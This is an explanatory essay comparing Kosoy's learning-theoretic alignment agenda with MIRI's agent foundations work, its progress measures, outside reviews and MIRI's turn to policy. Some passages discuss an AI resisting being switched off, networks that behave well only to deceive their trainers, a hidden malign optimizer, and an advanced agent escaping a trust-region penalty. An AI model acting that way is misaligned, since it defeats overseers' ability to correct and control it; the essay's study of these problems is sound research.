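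Concepts matter more where nobody can say what to guarantee, because a theorist then has no desideratum from which to derive an algorithm. A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* imagines asking an AI what a villain called Dr Nefarious will do. If the prediction is correct, Dr Nefarious can manipulate whoever reads it by choosing his behaviour with the reader in mind, but a prediction that doesn't depend on what he will do is useless. People could avoid the problem by not asking, but they may need the answer to make a good decision. The commenter argues that we don't know how to write down a goal that would avoid the problem and still be useful, even though the problem looks like a malign agent inside the AI's model.

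### Does the theory describe trained networks?

Kosoy admitted to Byrnes that theorists can prove little about deep reinforcement learning because they understand deep learning poorly. In 2023 she thought it plausible that networks such as transformers already learn according to the kind of prior she is looking for. She didn't prioritize studying this, partly because many academics already study deep learning and partly because a breakthrough might speed up AI capabilities.

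Her way of classifying the problem has spread beyond her own programme. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats a model that does well in training but acts unsafely elsewhere as a failure of learning, and includes a hidden optimizer among the possible causes. The agenda aims to understand how training shapes what a model does in new situations, but it does not present an established theory of this.

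*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies a method closer to current practice. Developers often train a language model with rewards while penalizing it for moving too far from a trusted model. The paper shows that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the trusted model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trustworthy person would do. An uncertain predictor gives some probability to things the person would never do, and Kosoy's best-of-five scheme could then make such acts even more likely.

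Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model and found signs that their theory is relevant in practice, though today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They propose to replace "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Kosoy's delegative agent already follows such a rule when it decides whether to ask its adviser. Cohen and colleagues thus used a theory of Bayesian learners to identify a weakness in a method that developers use on neural networks, and the remedy they proposed was a stricter desideratum.

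Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, go further and argue that even a very advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments for the opposite view, including Christiano's simulation attack and the idea that a network might behave well only to deceive its trainers. They point out that most of these arguments are stories about a subroutine inside the imitator. If they are right, the Hippocratic AI's prediction of what the user will do next is much less worrying than Byrnes feared. But the AI also has to predict how well each action will turn out, and imitation isn't enough for that because the prediction has to be better than the user's own judgement.

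## How does each side tell whether it is making progress?

Nobody can yet test either strategy by building a very capable AI from it and seeing whether the AI is safe, so researchers need earlier signs of progress. Kosoy looks at theorems and the theory they form together. MIRI looked at whether people could think and talk about a subject without lapsing into nonsense.

### Theorems, and the theory around them

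Anyone who can follow the mathematics can check some of Kosoy's progress. Her later designs assume less about the people involved than her first one did, and the regret of the efficient bandit learner improved from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $\sqrt T$.

But a stronger theorem isn't much progress if it belongs to the wrong theory. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives a broader test of whether a theory is on the right track. She starts with plausible assumptions and tries to build a theory on them. She counts it as evidence for the theory if it turns out to be rich, fits with other bodies of knowledge, explains things or is useful in practice. If no such theory results, she has probably still learned something.

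Kosoy applies the test to expected utility maximization. Several well-known theorems derive it from a few axioms about rational choice, and critics usually attack one of the axioms. She thinks they miss the point, because such a theorem is only a piece of evidence and nobody should expect a conclusive proof of a philosophical claim. She gives more weight to the theories people have built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory.

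One of her own papers is a small example of such connections. "Forecasting Using Incomplete Models" uses methods from logical induction to predict ordinary sequences that have nothing to do with logic. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists it among the institute's notable results on world-models.

A theory can be rich, well connected and good at explaining things without making any AI safer. Practical usefulness is the only direct test of whether it does, and that is likely to come last. In 2023 Kosoy thought progress had been pretty good for the hours people had put in, and she had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole programme. She said that most of the work remained, and that it was much harder to say whether a solution would arrive in time.

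A construction can also be correct without answering the question researchers meant to ask. Logical induction isn't Bayesian, and some researchers wondered whether a Bayesian version was possible. Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen found a Bayesian prior that trusts the beliefs of a logical inductor, which must keep supplying them. The result formally counts as a Bayesian that reasons well about mathematics, but the logical inductor does the difficult reasoning, so the term "Bayesian" allowed more than people wanted. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) calls the solution arguably cheating and adds that it may have no desirable new properties.

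### Clarity that other people can pick up

In 2018 Nate Soares admitted that MIRI's kind of progress was hard to show. People had to recognize it mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. He was encouraged when separate lines of work began to help each other. For example, while working on MIRI's newer research, he came across a solution to the original version of its "tiling agents" problem, about how an agent can trust the successors it builds. He also thought newcomers should be able to skip the old confusions, and wrote that a fourteen-year-old could now do this for AI risk by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

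Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, quotes an email in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, describes progress in AI safety as mainly progress in "conceptual clarity". His example is the off-switch. At first, people joke that holding it might be dangerous. Later they see the open problem of utility indifference, which is how to give an AI goals that make it neither want nor resist being switched off. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for solving this problem failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counts the proposal as a lot of progress, because anyone who knows about it also knows there is a problem to solve.

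Yudkowsky also distrusts difficult proofs. If MIRI's solution to a problem looks hard, he takes this as a sign that its researchers are still flailing. He expects the techniques that end up in a safe AI to have a core idea that takes three paragraphs to explain and that most reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He gives the example of causal models, whose central idea is simple, although people have proved many complicated things about it.

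This may be true of good ideas, but it makes them hard for an outsider to recognize. An idea that sounds obvious may become the core of a future technique, or it may be trivial. Researchers can't safely rely on their own feeling of clarity either. Garrabrant's informal conjecture about counterfactuals seemed sensible until somebody described an agent for which it failed. Passing an idea on is a better test, since the next person may try to use it and find that it doesn't work. But people can pass on mistakes too. Eighteenth-century chemists taught each other a clear theory of fire in which burning things released a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist.

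MIRI made this test harder to apply by deciding to keep most new results private by default. Soares expected researchers to think more freely if they didn't have to worry that an idea might speed up AI capabilities. He acknowledged that MIRI would get less scientific feedback from outside, and that donors would find it harder to judge the work. These drawbacks are especially serious if progress means giving other people concepts they can use.

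### MIRI's yearly scores

MIRI did try to put numbers on its progress. It predicted how far it would get in each research area during a year and then scored the result on a scale from 1 ("limited") through 3 ("modest") to 5 ("sizable"). One large result earned a higher score than many small ones. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives these figures for the first three years, with the prediction before the arrow and the result after it:

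| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and reasoning from inside the world | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter agents ("Vingean reflection") | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Tolerance of errors | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Specifying values | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Eight of the fifteen predictions were exactly right, and the average miss was 0.93 points. Predicting "modest" every time would have given an average miss of 1.13 points, so MIRI's forecasts were only slightly better.

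MIRI's least accurate predictions about its own progress are the most informative. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) explains that MIRI planned to give Vingean reflection less attention because the area had seen no major advance since 2012. Logical induction then turned out to solve several of the open problems in Vingean reflection. Meanwhile, MIRI made less progress than it expected on error tolerance and value specification, where it had planned to do more. MIRI took the surprise as some evidence that logical uncertainty is central to many other puzzles. It also suggests that the attention a problem gets may be a poor guide to when progress on it will come.

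These are MIRI's scores for its own work, and some of the predictions came late. Soares reported his expectations for 2015 only after the year had ended. MIRI (2016) published his predictions for 2016 in August, in a post that also promised a sizable new result on logical uncertainty, though Soares said he had made the predictions earlier in the year. (MIRI's review of 2017 gives the 2016 prediction for that area as 3, but Soares had written "sizable", which is 5.)

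In 2018 MIRI also merged most of the last three areas into a new one called robust delegation. Its 2016 predictions for the three areas had been off by 3, 2 and 1 points, but after the merger the combined prediction was off by only 1 point, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. MIRI warned that the merger made its predictions look more accurate than they were.

Garrabrant took over making the predictions for 2018, and the scores were lower than predicted in three of the five new areas. Embedded world-models scored 1 instead of the predicted 3, decision theory 2 instead of 3, and robust delegation 1 instead of 2. Subsystem alignment and a category for everything else both scored 2, as predicted. But the scores covered only public research, and MIRI had kept more of its work private than Garrabrant expected. MIRI said the scores were therefore not a good proxy for its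 overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell how much it would publish.

### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, had to decide how much to give MIRI. It found the research so hard to evaluate that it set up a review of five of MIRI's best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part. Daniel Dewey, on Open Philanthropy's staff, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it related to safety.

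The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" on the whole. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It would have recommended $1.5 million a year for two years if it had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible.

Before the reviews, Soares estimated how outside reviewers would rate four of the papers. One was an unfinished draft by Kosoy, so the exercise covered both strategies.

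| Paper | Forecast: bad / so-so / good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Sound, but of doubtful importance |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 35% / 57% / 8% | Little that was new, and gaps in the main proof |
| "Optimal Predictors" (Kosoy's draft) | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive |

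The last paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about software that can reason about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, to any chosen depth. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the technical advisers thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but rated it less promising than usual for safety. This adviser expected real AI systems to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it helped. A proof can therefore be difficult and impressive without being relevant, much as Yudkowsky feared.

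An advantage of theorems is that people can find and repair gaps in their proofs, as they did with the second paper. That would be much harder to do with somebody's sense of having become less confused. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found the paper's result incorrect. One reviewer worked through the argument and listed several steps that didn't follow as written. Soares agreed that the proof was a bit lax, and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

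The criticism of "Inductive Coherence" was more fundamental. The paper is about methods that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise those probabilities with more computing time. It defines a property that a good method should have and proves that some algorithm has it. One reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason to think this was the right property. Part of the property concerns sequences in which each statement implies the next, and the reviewer asked why anyone making a decision should care about such sequences.

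The algorithm's running time also grows doubly exponentially. If the $n$th revision took $2^{2^n}$ steps, the fifth would need about 4 billion steps and the sixth about 18 billion billion. Anyone who had to act after an early revision would have no guarantee that the current probability was close to the final one. One of the technical advisers added that the method could treat an unproved claim as certain, as long as more computation would correct the mistake. A weaker method that reports its uncertainty might be safer.

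That adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of better research. Q-learning, a popular way of training agents from rewards, systematically overestimates how well things will go. Researchers identified this bias in a real system and developed double Q-learning to correct it. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but thought existing machine-learning researchers were well placed to do it without MIRI.

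He also agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on unbounded delays was especially compelling alone. The first gives a method that respects logic, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than 1. The second gives a method that learns patterns, such as that a distant digit of $\pi$ is as likely to be a 5 as a 3. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simple ways of achieving these two goals were incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Soares counted the "doubly exponential" running time as progress because the existing ideal methods couldn't be computed at all.

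This is a good reply, especially since Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that the second paper was mostly exciting in the context of the first. Reviewers who judged the papers separately could easily miss that. But logical induction's guarantees also hold only in the long run, so they don't show how a system behaves when it has to stop thinking and act, which is what the adviser wanted to know.

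Open Philanthropy wasn't very confident in its verdict, because few people were clearly qualified to give one. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their reaction was weak evidence against MIRI, but a funder also had little basis for judging MIRI's progress. The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

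### Different reasons for the same research

People also judge this research differently because they expect different things from it. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four arguments for the work, which they call by an older MIRI name, "highly reliable agent designs".

The most modest case for the research is that it teaches people something useful about safety, whether or not it is the best thing to work on. A stronger case is that nobody can align advanced AI without becoming less confused about agency, even if no exact theory ever results. The other two cases rest on the hope of a precise theory. In one, the theory would let engineers build an advanced AI from the ground up and understand how it reasons. In the other, it would let people predict roughly what any AI will do, even one built by methods its developers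 don't understand.

Rice and Manheim express the difference between these two hopes in logical notation. Let $P(x)$ mean that people can understand and predict how AI system $x$ will act. A theory for building needs only

$$\exists x\,P(x),$$

which means that there is at least one such system, while a theory for predicting needs

$$\forall x\,P(x),$$

which means that it works for every system. A neural network that defied the theory would refute the second claim and leave the first untouched. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the research on the grounds of prediction, although some critics seemed to think that this was the aim. The alignment researcher John Wentworth does pursue it.

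The objections differ as well. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for anyone to build further levels of theory on them. A precise economics, by comparison, would lead from individual preferences to markets and from markets to inflation. Dewey argued that even a precise theory may not help. AIXI is precise, but it doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Others say that research on machine-learning safety also reduces confusion and may do it better. Wei Dai criticized even the modest case, giving the risk of speeding up AI capabilities as a reason for giving up research on decision theory.

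Researchers don't always make the same case for their work. In 2018 Demski said he didn't think there was a "true rationality" out in the world to find, and that he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused. In 2020 he expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. An advance in clarity might count as progress on the 2018 view but fall short on the 2020 view.

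Kosoy's programme comes closest to the case for building, since she wants a design that provably does what its users want. Each theorem about a specially constructed agent can be progress towards such a design, even if it doesn't describe the networks that companies train today. But developers would then have to build her kind of agent in time.

### Would more researchers help?

Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning a team four times as large won't finish in close to a quarter of the time. Skilled newcomers with their own vision tend to start a new direction instead of advancing an existing one. In 2018, Soares also called precisely naming the alignment problem a "serial challenge", since researchers can't clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. Before MIRI began its engineering-heavy projects, it only knew how to speed up its research with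 a rather unusual kind of mathematician.

Suppose a share $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence, and the rest divides perfectly among the researchers. With $N$ times as many people, the project takes this fraction of the original time:

$$s+\frac{1-s}{N}.$$

If none of the work has to be done in sequence, four times as many people can finish it in a quarter of the original time. If half of it does, they need 62.5% of the original time, and no number of extra people can bring this below 50%.

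In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replied that Soares's claim is not at all true of her programme, which has various "shovel-ready" problems that people can work on in parallel. For example, one person can look for a better bound for password games while another looks for an efficient bandit algorithm. She wrote the article partly to bring more researchers to these problems, and the nonprofit ALTER had announced a prize for work on the agenda.

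By Soares's standard this should be a good sign, because he thinks fields grow quickly once somebody has formalized their central intuitions. But researchers can divide up a badly chosen problem just as easily as a good one. Some of Kosoy's programme also had to be done in sequence, since she and Appel had to settle on infra-Bayesian hypotheses before anyone could prove regret bounds for agents that use them. Kosoy's answer to Soares's doubt is weakest for choices of that kind and strongest for the theorems that follow from them.

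People outside the programme have begun to take up its problems. Aryal and colleagues turned infra-Bayesian ideas into a working agent in 2026. AISI includes one of Kosoy's problems in its research agenda and cites her work from 2022 and 2023. The problem is to find a class of hypotheses that favours simple descriptions and lets an agent plan optimally in time polynomial in the length of those descriptions. AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for the most advanced AI. Another question in the agenda, about agents with an internal channel for running computations, closely resembles Turing reinforcement learning, though AISI doesn't cite Kosoy there.

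Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of AI safety research, treats agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda as separate programmes, listing ten papers for agent foundations and six for the learning-theoretic agenda. These numbers are small, and being listed shows interest rather than success. AISI lists both of its questions as new problems on which it knows of no prior work.

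## What did MIRI give up after 2020, and why?

MIRI no longer has an agent foundations team. It is easy to assume that MIRI tested its theory, found that it didn't work and dropped it. In fact MIRI gave up different things in different years:

| When | What MIRI gave up | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Its main focus since 2017, a search for new ways to build AI | Agent foundations, and some attempts to rescue the 2017 work |
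| 2023 | Technical research as its top priority | Smaller research programmes, including agent foundations |
| June 2024 | The agent foundations team | Policy, communication and some other alignment research |

At each step, an important part of the reason was that results would probably come too late.

### The research that started in 2017

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013 to 2017. MIRI then turned to new projects that needed much more engineering, and kept most of the results private. Nate Soares later described the part of this work that excited him most as an attempt to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent.

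The motive was similar to that for deconfusion. Gradient descent can produce a network that works without its developers understanding how. MIRI's strategy at the time called for developers who could say which problem each part of their AI was solving, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no unforeseen weaknesses. These developers would then use a limited AI to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one, giving humanity time to think.

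This plan depended heavily on timing, because a new method of building AI is of little use if somebody has already built a dangerous system with the old one. An explanation of counterfactuals, by contrast, might help whoever builds advanced AI, whatever method they use.

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive. Soares and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the projects, while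 others moved to new experiments or left.

Outsiders can learn little from this failure because they don't know what MIRI tried. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year, nearly nine times the grant it made after its critical reviews of MIRI in 2016. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader was still asking for a list of the institute's outputs and budgets for the last several years. The reader suggested that MIRI could report the hours worked on a project and whether it was still going, even if the project was too dangerous to describe.

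### What the 2020 decision left alone

In 2020 MIRI was scaling back only the research directions it had started in 2017, according to one of its employees. Work on decision theory, embedded agents and related problems continued, though it had not been MIRI's main focus for several years. Some readers had thought MIRI was giving up agent foundations. One of them explained that he had used the phrase broadly, for any attempt to understand agency from the ground up.

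The 2020 update lists two pieces of research, one from each strategy, as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which let a theorist draw the line between an agent and its environment in different places. MIRI valued them as a new way of thinking about agency, because researchers often get stuck when they look at a problem in the wrong way or lack a simple formalism for testing their intuitions. The other was infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI liked because it seemed to apply to so many problems, including non-realizability, decision theory, and combining probability with logic.

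MIRI supported both Garrabrant's kind of work and Vanessa Kosoy's, and it praised infra-Bayesianism largely for helping with the puzzles that "Embedded Agency" had described. In 2024, the *Agent Foundations* web page of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, still listed Kosoy as a research associate at MIRI.

### Looking for a new plan

In December 2020 MIRI was considering whether to become a home for many different approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or use ideas from the 2017 projects in another form. It spent much of the next two years looking for a better plan, while also supporting its older research on a smaller scale and publishing long discussions with other people working on AI risk.

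In 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said that the institute had no plan of its own for solving alignment. MIRI wanted to make sure somebody funded any idea with even a tiny scrap of hope, whether or not MIRI did the work. But it would commit the whole institute only to an idea with significant hope, and it knew of none.

Bensinger also said that, as he understood Soares and Yudkowsky, they thought MIRI's earlier research was producing results, but too slowly to help determine whether humanity survived. He noted that neither had checked his description. If he was right, MIRI's leaders could lower their hopes for logical induction or Cartesian frames without finding any mistake in that work.

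In the same discussion, Kosoy disagreed with MIRI's leaders about which kind of AI people should try to align first. They favoured one that would do a single limited task without causing harmful side effects. Their standard toy task was to put a strawberry on a plate. Kosoy thought this might be harder than building an AI that works out what people value and acts on it. To her, an agent's utility function seems to be a natural concept that should have a fairly short mathematical definition, whereas the concept of "harmful side effects" has a great deal of hidden complexity.

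Yudkowsky answered that learning human values would be much harder. The AI would have to work out what people want in situations far beyond anything in its training, and the people rating its answers could be fooled. Even if Kosoy was right about the difficulty, Bensinger didn't think anyone could get such an AI working within a few months or years of learning how to build very capable AI, and by then somebody else might have caused a disaster. Kosoy replied that she hoped for a future in which researchers would understand alignment long before anyone knew how to build very capable AI.

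Much of this disagreement was therefore about the order of events. Kosoy's strategy requires the theory to be finished before the technology arrives. MIRI wanted a plan that could work even if the theory was unfinished by then, but it didn't have one.

### From research to policy

In 2023 MIRI moved towards speaking to the public. Yudkowsky gave a TED talk and wrote an article in *TIME* that called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new training runs. MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was no longer its top priority, at least for the foreseeable future, and that Malo Bourgon would become chief executive.

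Bourgon explained MIRI's new strategy in January 2024. It had three objectives: to get governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to continue some research. Policy and communication would probably take priority over research.

Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. The public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. He still considered a policy solution very unlikely, but he knew of no plan more likely to work.

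A poll of most of MIRI's researchers in the autumn of 2023 found that they expected to have little time. Their median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one estimate of 52.

The announcement also recorded a dissent from one MIRI staff member, who agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but thought research was its greater strength. This person wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards. They also expected influencing AI companies and scientific advisers to achieve more than trying to win regulation within one to three years.

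Most commenters welcomed the announcement. One critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

### The end of the Agent Foundations team

A few months later MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI advanced, they increasingly doubted that this type of work would produce significant results in time.

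MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal and financial structure but raise its own money, as the research group AI Impacts did. They decided that it made most sense to part ways. MIRI praised the team's work and didn't say that any of its results were wrong.

Demski (2024) gave his own account in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, when he had been without a job for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the decision had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications had taken more. He had no funding yet, so he asked readers to support him with small regular payments through the website Patreon. A commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then available to make up a year's salary.

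People inside and outside MIRI had told Demski to continue with roughly the same research, and he expected to. He now described his main programme as tiling agents, the old MIRI problem of when an agent can trust its successors. An agent can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, so it has to rely on general grounds, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. People have to do the same when deciding whether to trust an AI.

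Demski also planned to continue with deconfusion. He still thought that confusion about concepts such as human values was the main obstacle to AI safety. MIRI's leaders could agree with him about that and still disagree about what to do, since the most important problem might take too long to solve.

He had changed his mind more about secrecy. He wrote that people at MIRI had assumed something would happen if they came up with a good enough idea, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought that secret research went more slowly because it got less feedback, although some people at MIRI believed the opposite. If he is right, secrecy may have contributed to the slow progress that MIRI's leaders gave as a reason for stopping. He planned to write more in public and to open some of his research calls to anyone who wanted to listen.

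Readers of MIRI's announcement disagreed about the decision. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the research might be critical and that people should keep it going in case AI systems could soon speed it up. After talking to the team, this person decided that the researchers would be better off on their own than in an organization that had lost hope in their work, and began helping them set up a new one. Another reader agreed that the team needed an institutional home and called the lack of one the biggest problem.

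### How far does the argument from deadlines go?

Another reader objected that MIRI's new strategy made the research more valuable. MIRI wanted a pause in AI development, and the reader argued that the point of a pause is to use the extra time. The reader asked why MIRI wouldn't keep helping people who were working on problems that somebody would have to solve during the pause.

Suppose a research programme needs $W$ more years and dangerous AI will arrive in $T$ years. If a pause adds $D$ years, and researchers keep working through it, the chance that the programme helps is

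$$P(\text{the theory works})\times P(W<T+D).$$

For example, suppose the programme needs 15 years and dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20. The programme then has a 25% chance of finishing in time, which a ten-year pause would raise to 75%. But the pause doesn't help the programme if everyone stops working on the theory. One reader concluded that people should try to maximize the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights.

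Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, including projects that would be useful only if there was a pause. He said its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although he himself thought it was good that the research existed. This suggests that the deadline was not the whole reason, because even when MIRI planned for a world with more time, it preferred to look for other projects.

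The argument from deadlines also applies to Kosoy's programme, since she was less sure of finding a solution in time than of finding one at all. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, Kosoy (2023) set out her preferred plan, which begins by stopping, as far as possible, all AI capabilities work outside the plan. Researchers would then develop the theory until they could propose a safe design with high confidence, and test it cautiously before building a system that defends humanity against dangerous AI. She wrote that the theory had a long way to go, and that the most likely cause of failure was somebody else building an unaligned AI first.

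Kosoy therefore also wants a halt, and has said that she supports campaigns for a pause. Unlike MIRI, she treats a halt as a way to protect the research, which she is continuing in the meantime. She thinks a competent civilization would choose this plan, but admits that this alone doesn't show it is best for ours.

Kosoy also objects to the alternative that Yudkowsky and Soares favoured, partly because of the time it would take. They thought humanity should first make people more intelligent and let those people solve alignment. Kosoy expects that greatly increasing the intelligence of adults would be harder than aligning AI. Selecting for intelligence before birth looks more feasible to her but would take too long. She doubts that either route is safe, since a change that makes people much more intelligent might also damage their values in ways that are hard to detect. Even so, she thinks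 it might make sense to pursue raising intelligence alongside the theory.

A deadline could also affect how much evidence Kosoy waits for. One critic worried that she and Alex Appel might decide they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence by themselves. It would be based on *computational superimitation*, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that works out its user's goals from the program the user's mind is running, and then pursues them. Kosoy answered that she hoped somebody would build such an AI, but only once the theory was far more developed, researchers had tested its assumptions on small models, and it was no longer possible to wait because other projects were about to build unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She would support a moratorium that also applied to her own group. Without one, she would not promise to wait until academics agreed.

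An unfinished theory might still be useful. Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy and edits her lectures, thinks other researchers could learn from the agenda about dangers they had overlooked, or use parts of it in their own designs. He considers this outcome much worse than a provably aligned AI but far more likely. Clearer concepts could help in the same way, as Soares had always hoped. In both cases the benefit is harder to predict than that of a finished design, which makes it harder to judge whether the research is worthwhile.

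AI may shorten the research itself. Kosoy and Pathak worked on their 2026 paper for a few months with help from OpenAI's models, which took part in many brainstorming sessions and found relevant earlier work. Kosoy and Pathak mostly proved the first version of their main result themselves, and GPT-6 Astra then improved it. Several models drafted the proofs in the appendix over many rounds of correction.

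This kind of help probably suits Kosoy's strategy especially well, because she and Pathak already had a precise definition of regret and a proof for somebody to try to improve. It is harder to ask for an improvement to an idea that nobody has been able to state, although the brainstorming suggests that AI can contribute at that stage too. One reader of Kosoy's survey argued that people hoping to automate alignment research should think harder about what the automated researchers would work on, and suggested her open problems. But the same progress in AI brings the deadline closer, so faster proofs help only if $W$ falls by more than $T$ does.

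### Where the researchers are now

Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). She is also director of AI research at ALTER, the nonprofit that offered a prize for work on her agenda, and a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel. She describes her work in all three roles as the same research.

*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request by Kosoy, sought a year's salary and expenses for a third CORAL researcher and raised nothing. It lists the team as Kosoy and Appel, who had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI. The grants from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund went to Kosoy personally.

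By October 2026 Vinayak Pathak was also working at CORAL. ARIA and Coefficient Giving funded his paper with Kosoy. Coefficient Giving was formerly Open Philanthropy, whose reviewers had been sharply divided over Kosoy's draft ten years earlier.

In the funding request, Kosoy names three areas of work. The first is a theory of how learning algorithms exploit the regular ways in which the world's parts combine, which might explain why deep learning works so well. The second is agents that decide what to think about. The third is several agents learning about one another, where a good theory would have to avoid the grain-of-truth problem. The recent papers mostly lay groundwork for the third. Appel and Kosoy published their general regret bounds in April 2025, Kosoy's paper on ambiguous predictions followed in June, and the efficient bandit algorithm came out in October 2026.

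Kosoy has also tried to bring in more people. She put her lectures for MATS scholars online in 2024, and in January 2026 she invited applications to work with her through PIBBSS, a fellowship programme. Aryal and colleagues, a group of fifteen outside her laboratory and mostly at universities, built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The organization Kairos and the mentoring programme SPAR funded them.

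The former MIRI team has had no comparable organization to work in. Supporters created a network called AFFINE and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former team members, but they received relatively little, and the researchers seemed likely to keep applying for money separately. Demski has kept to the plan he described when he left. His 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport contains early results on tiling agents, and he still discusses decision theory in public, including with Kosoy.
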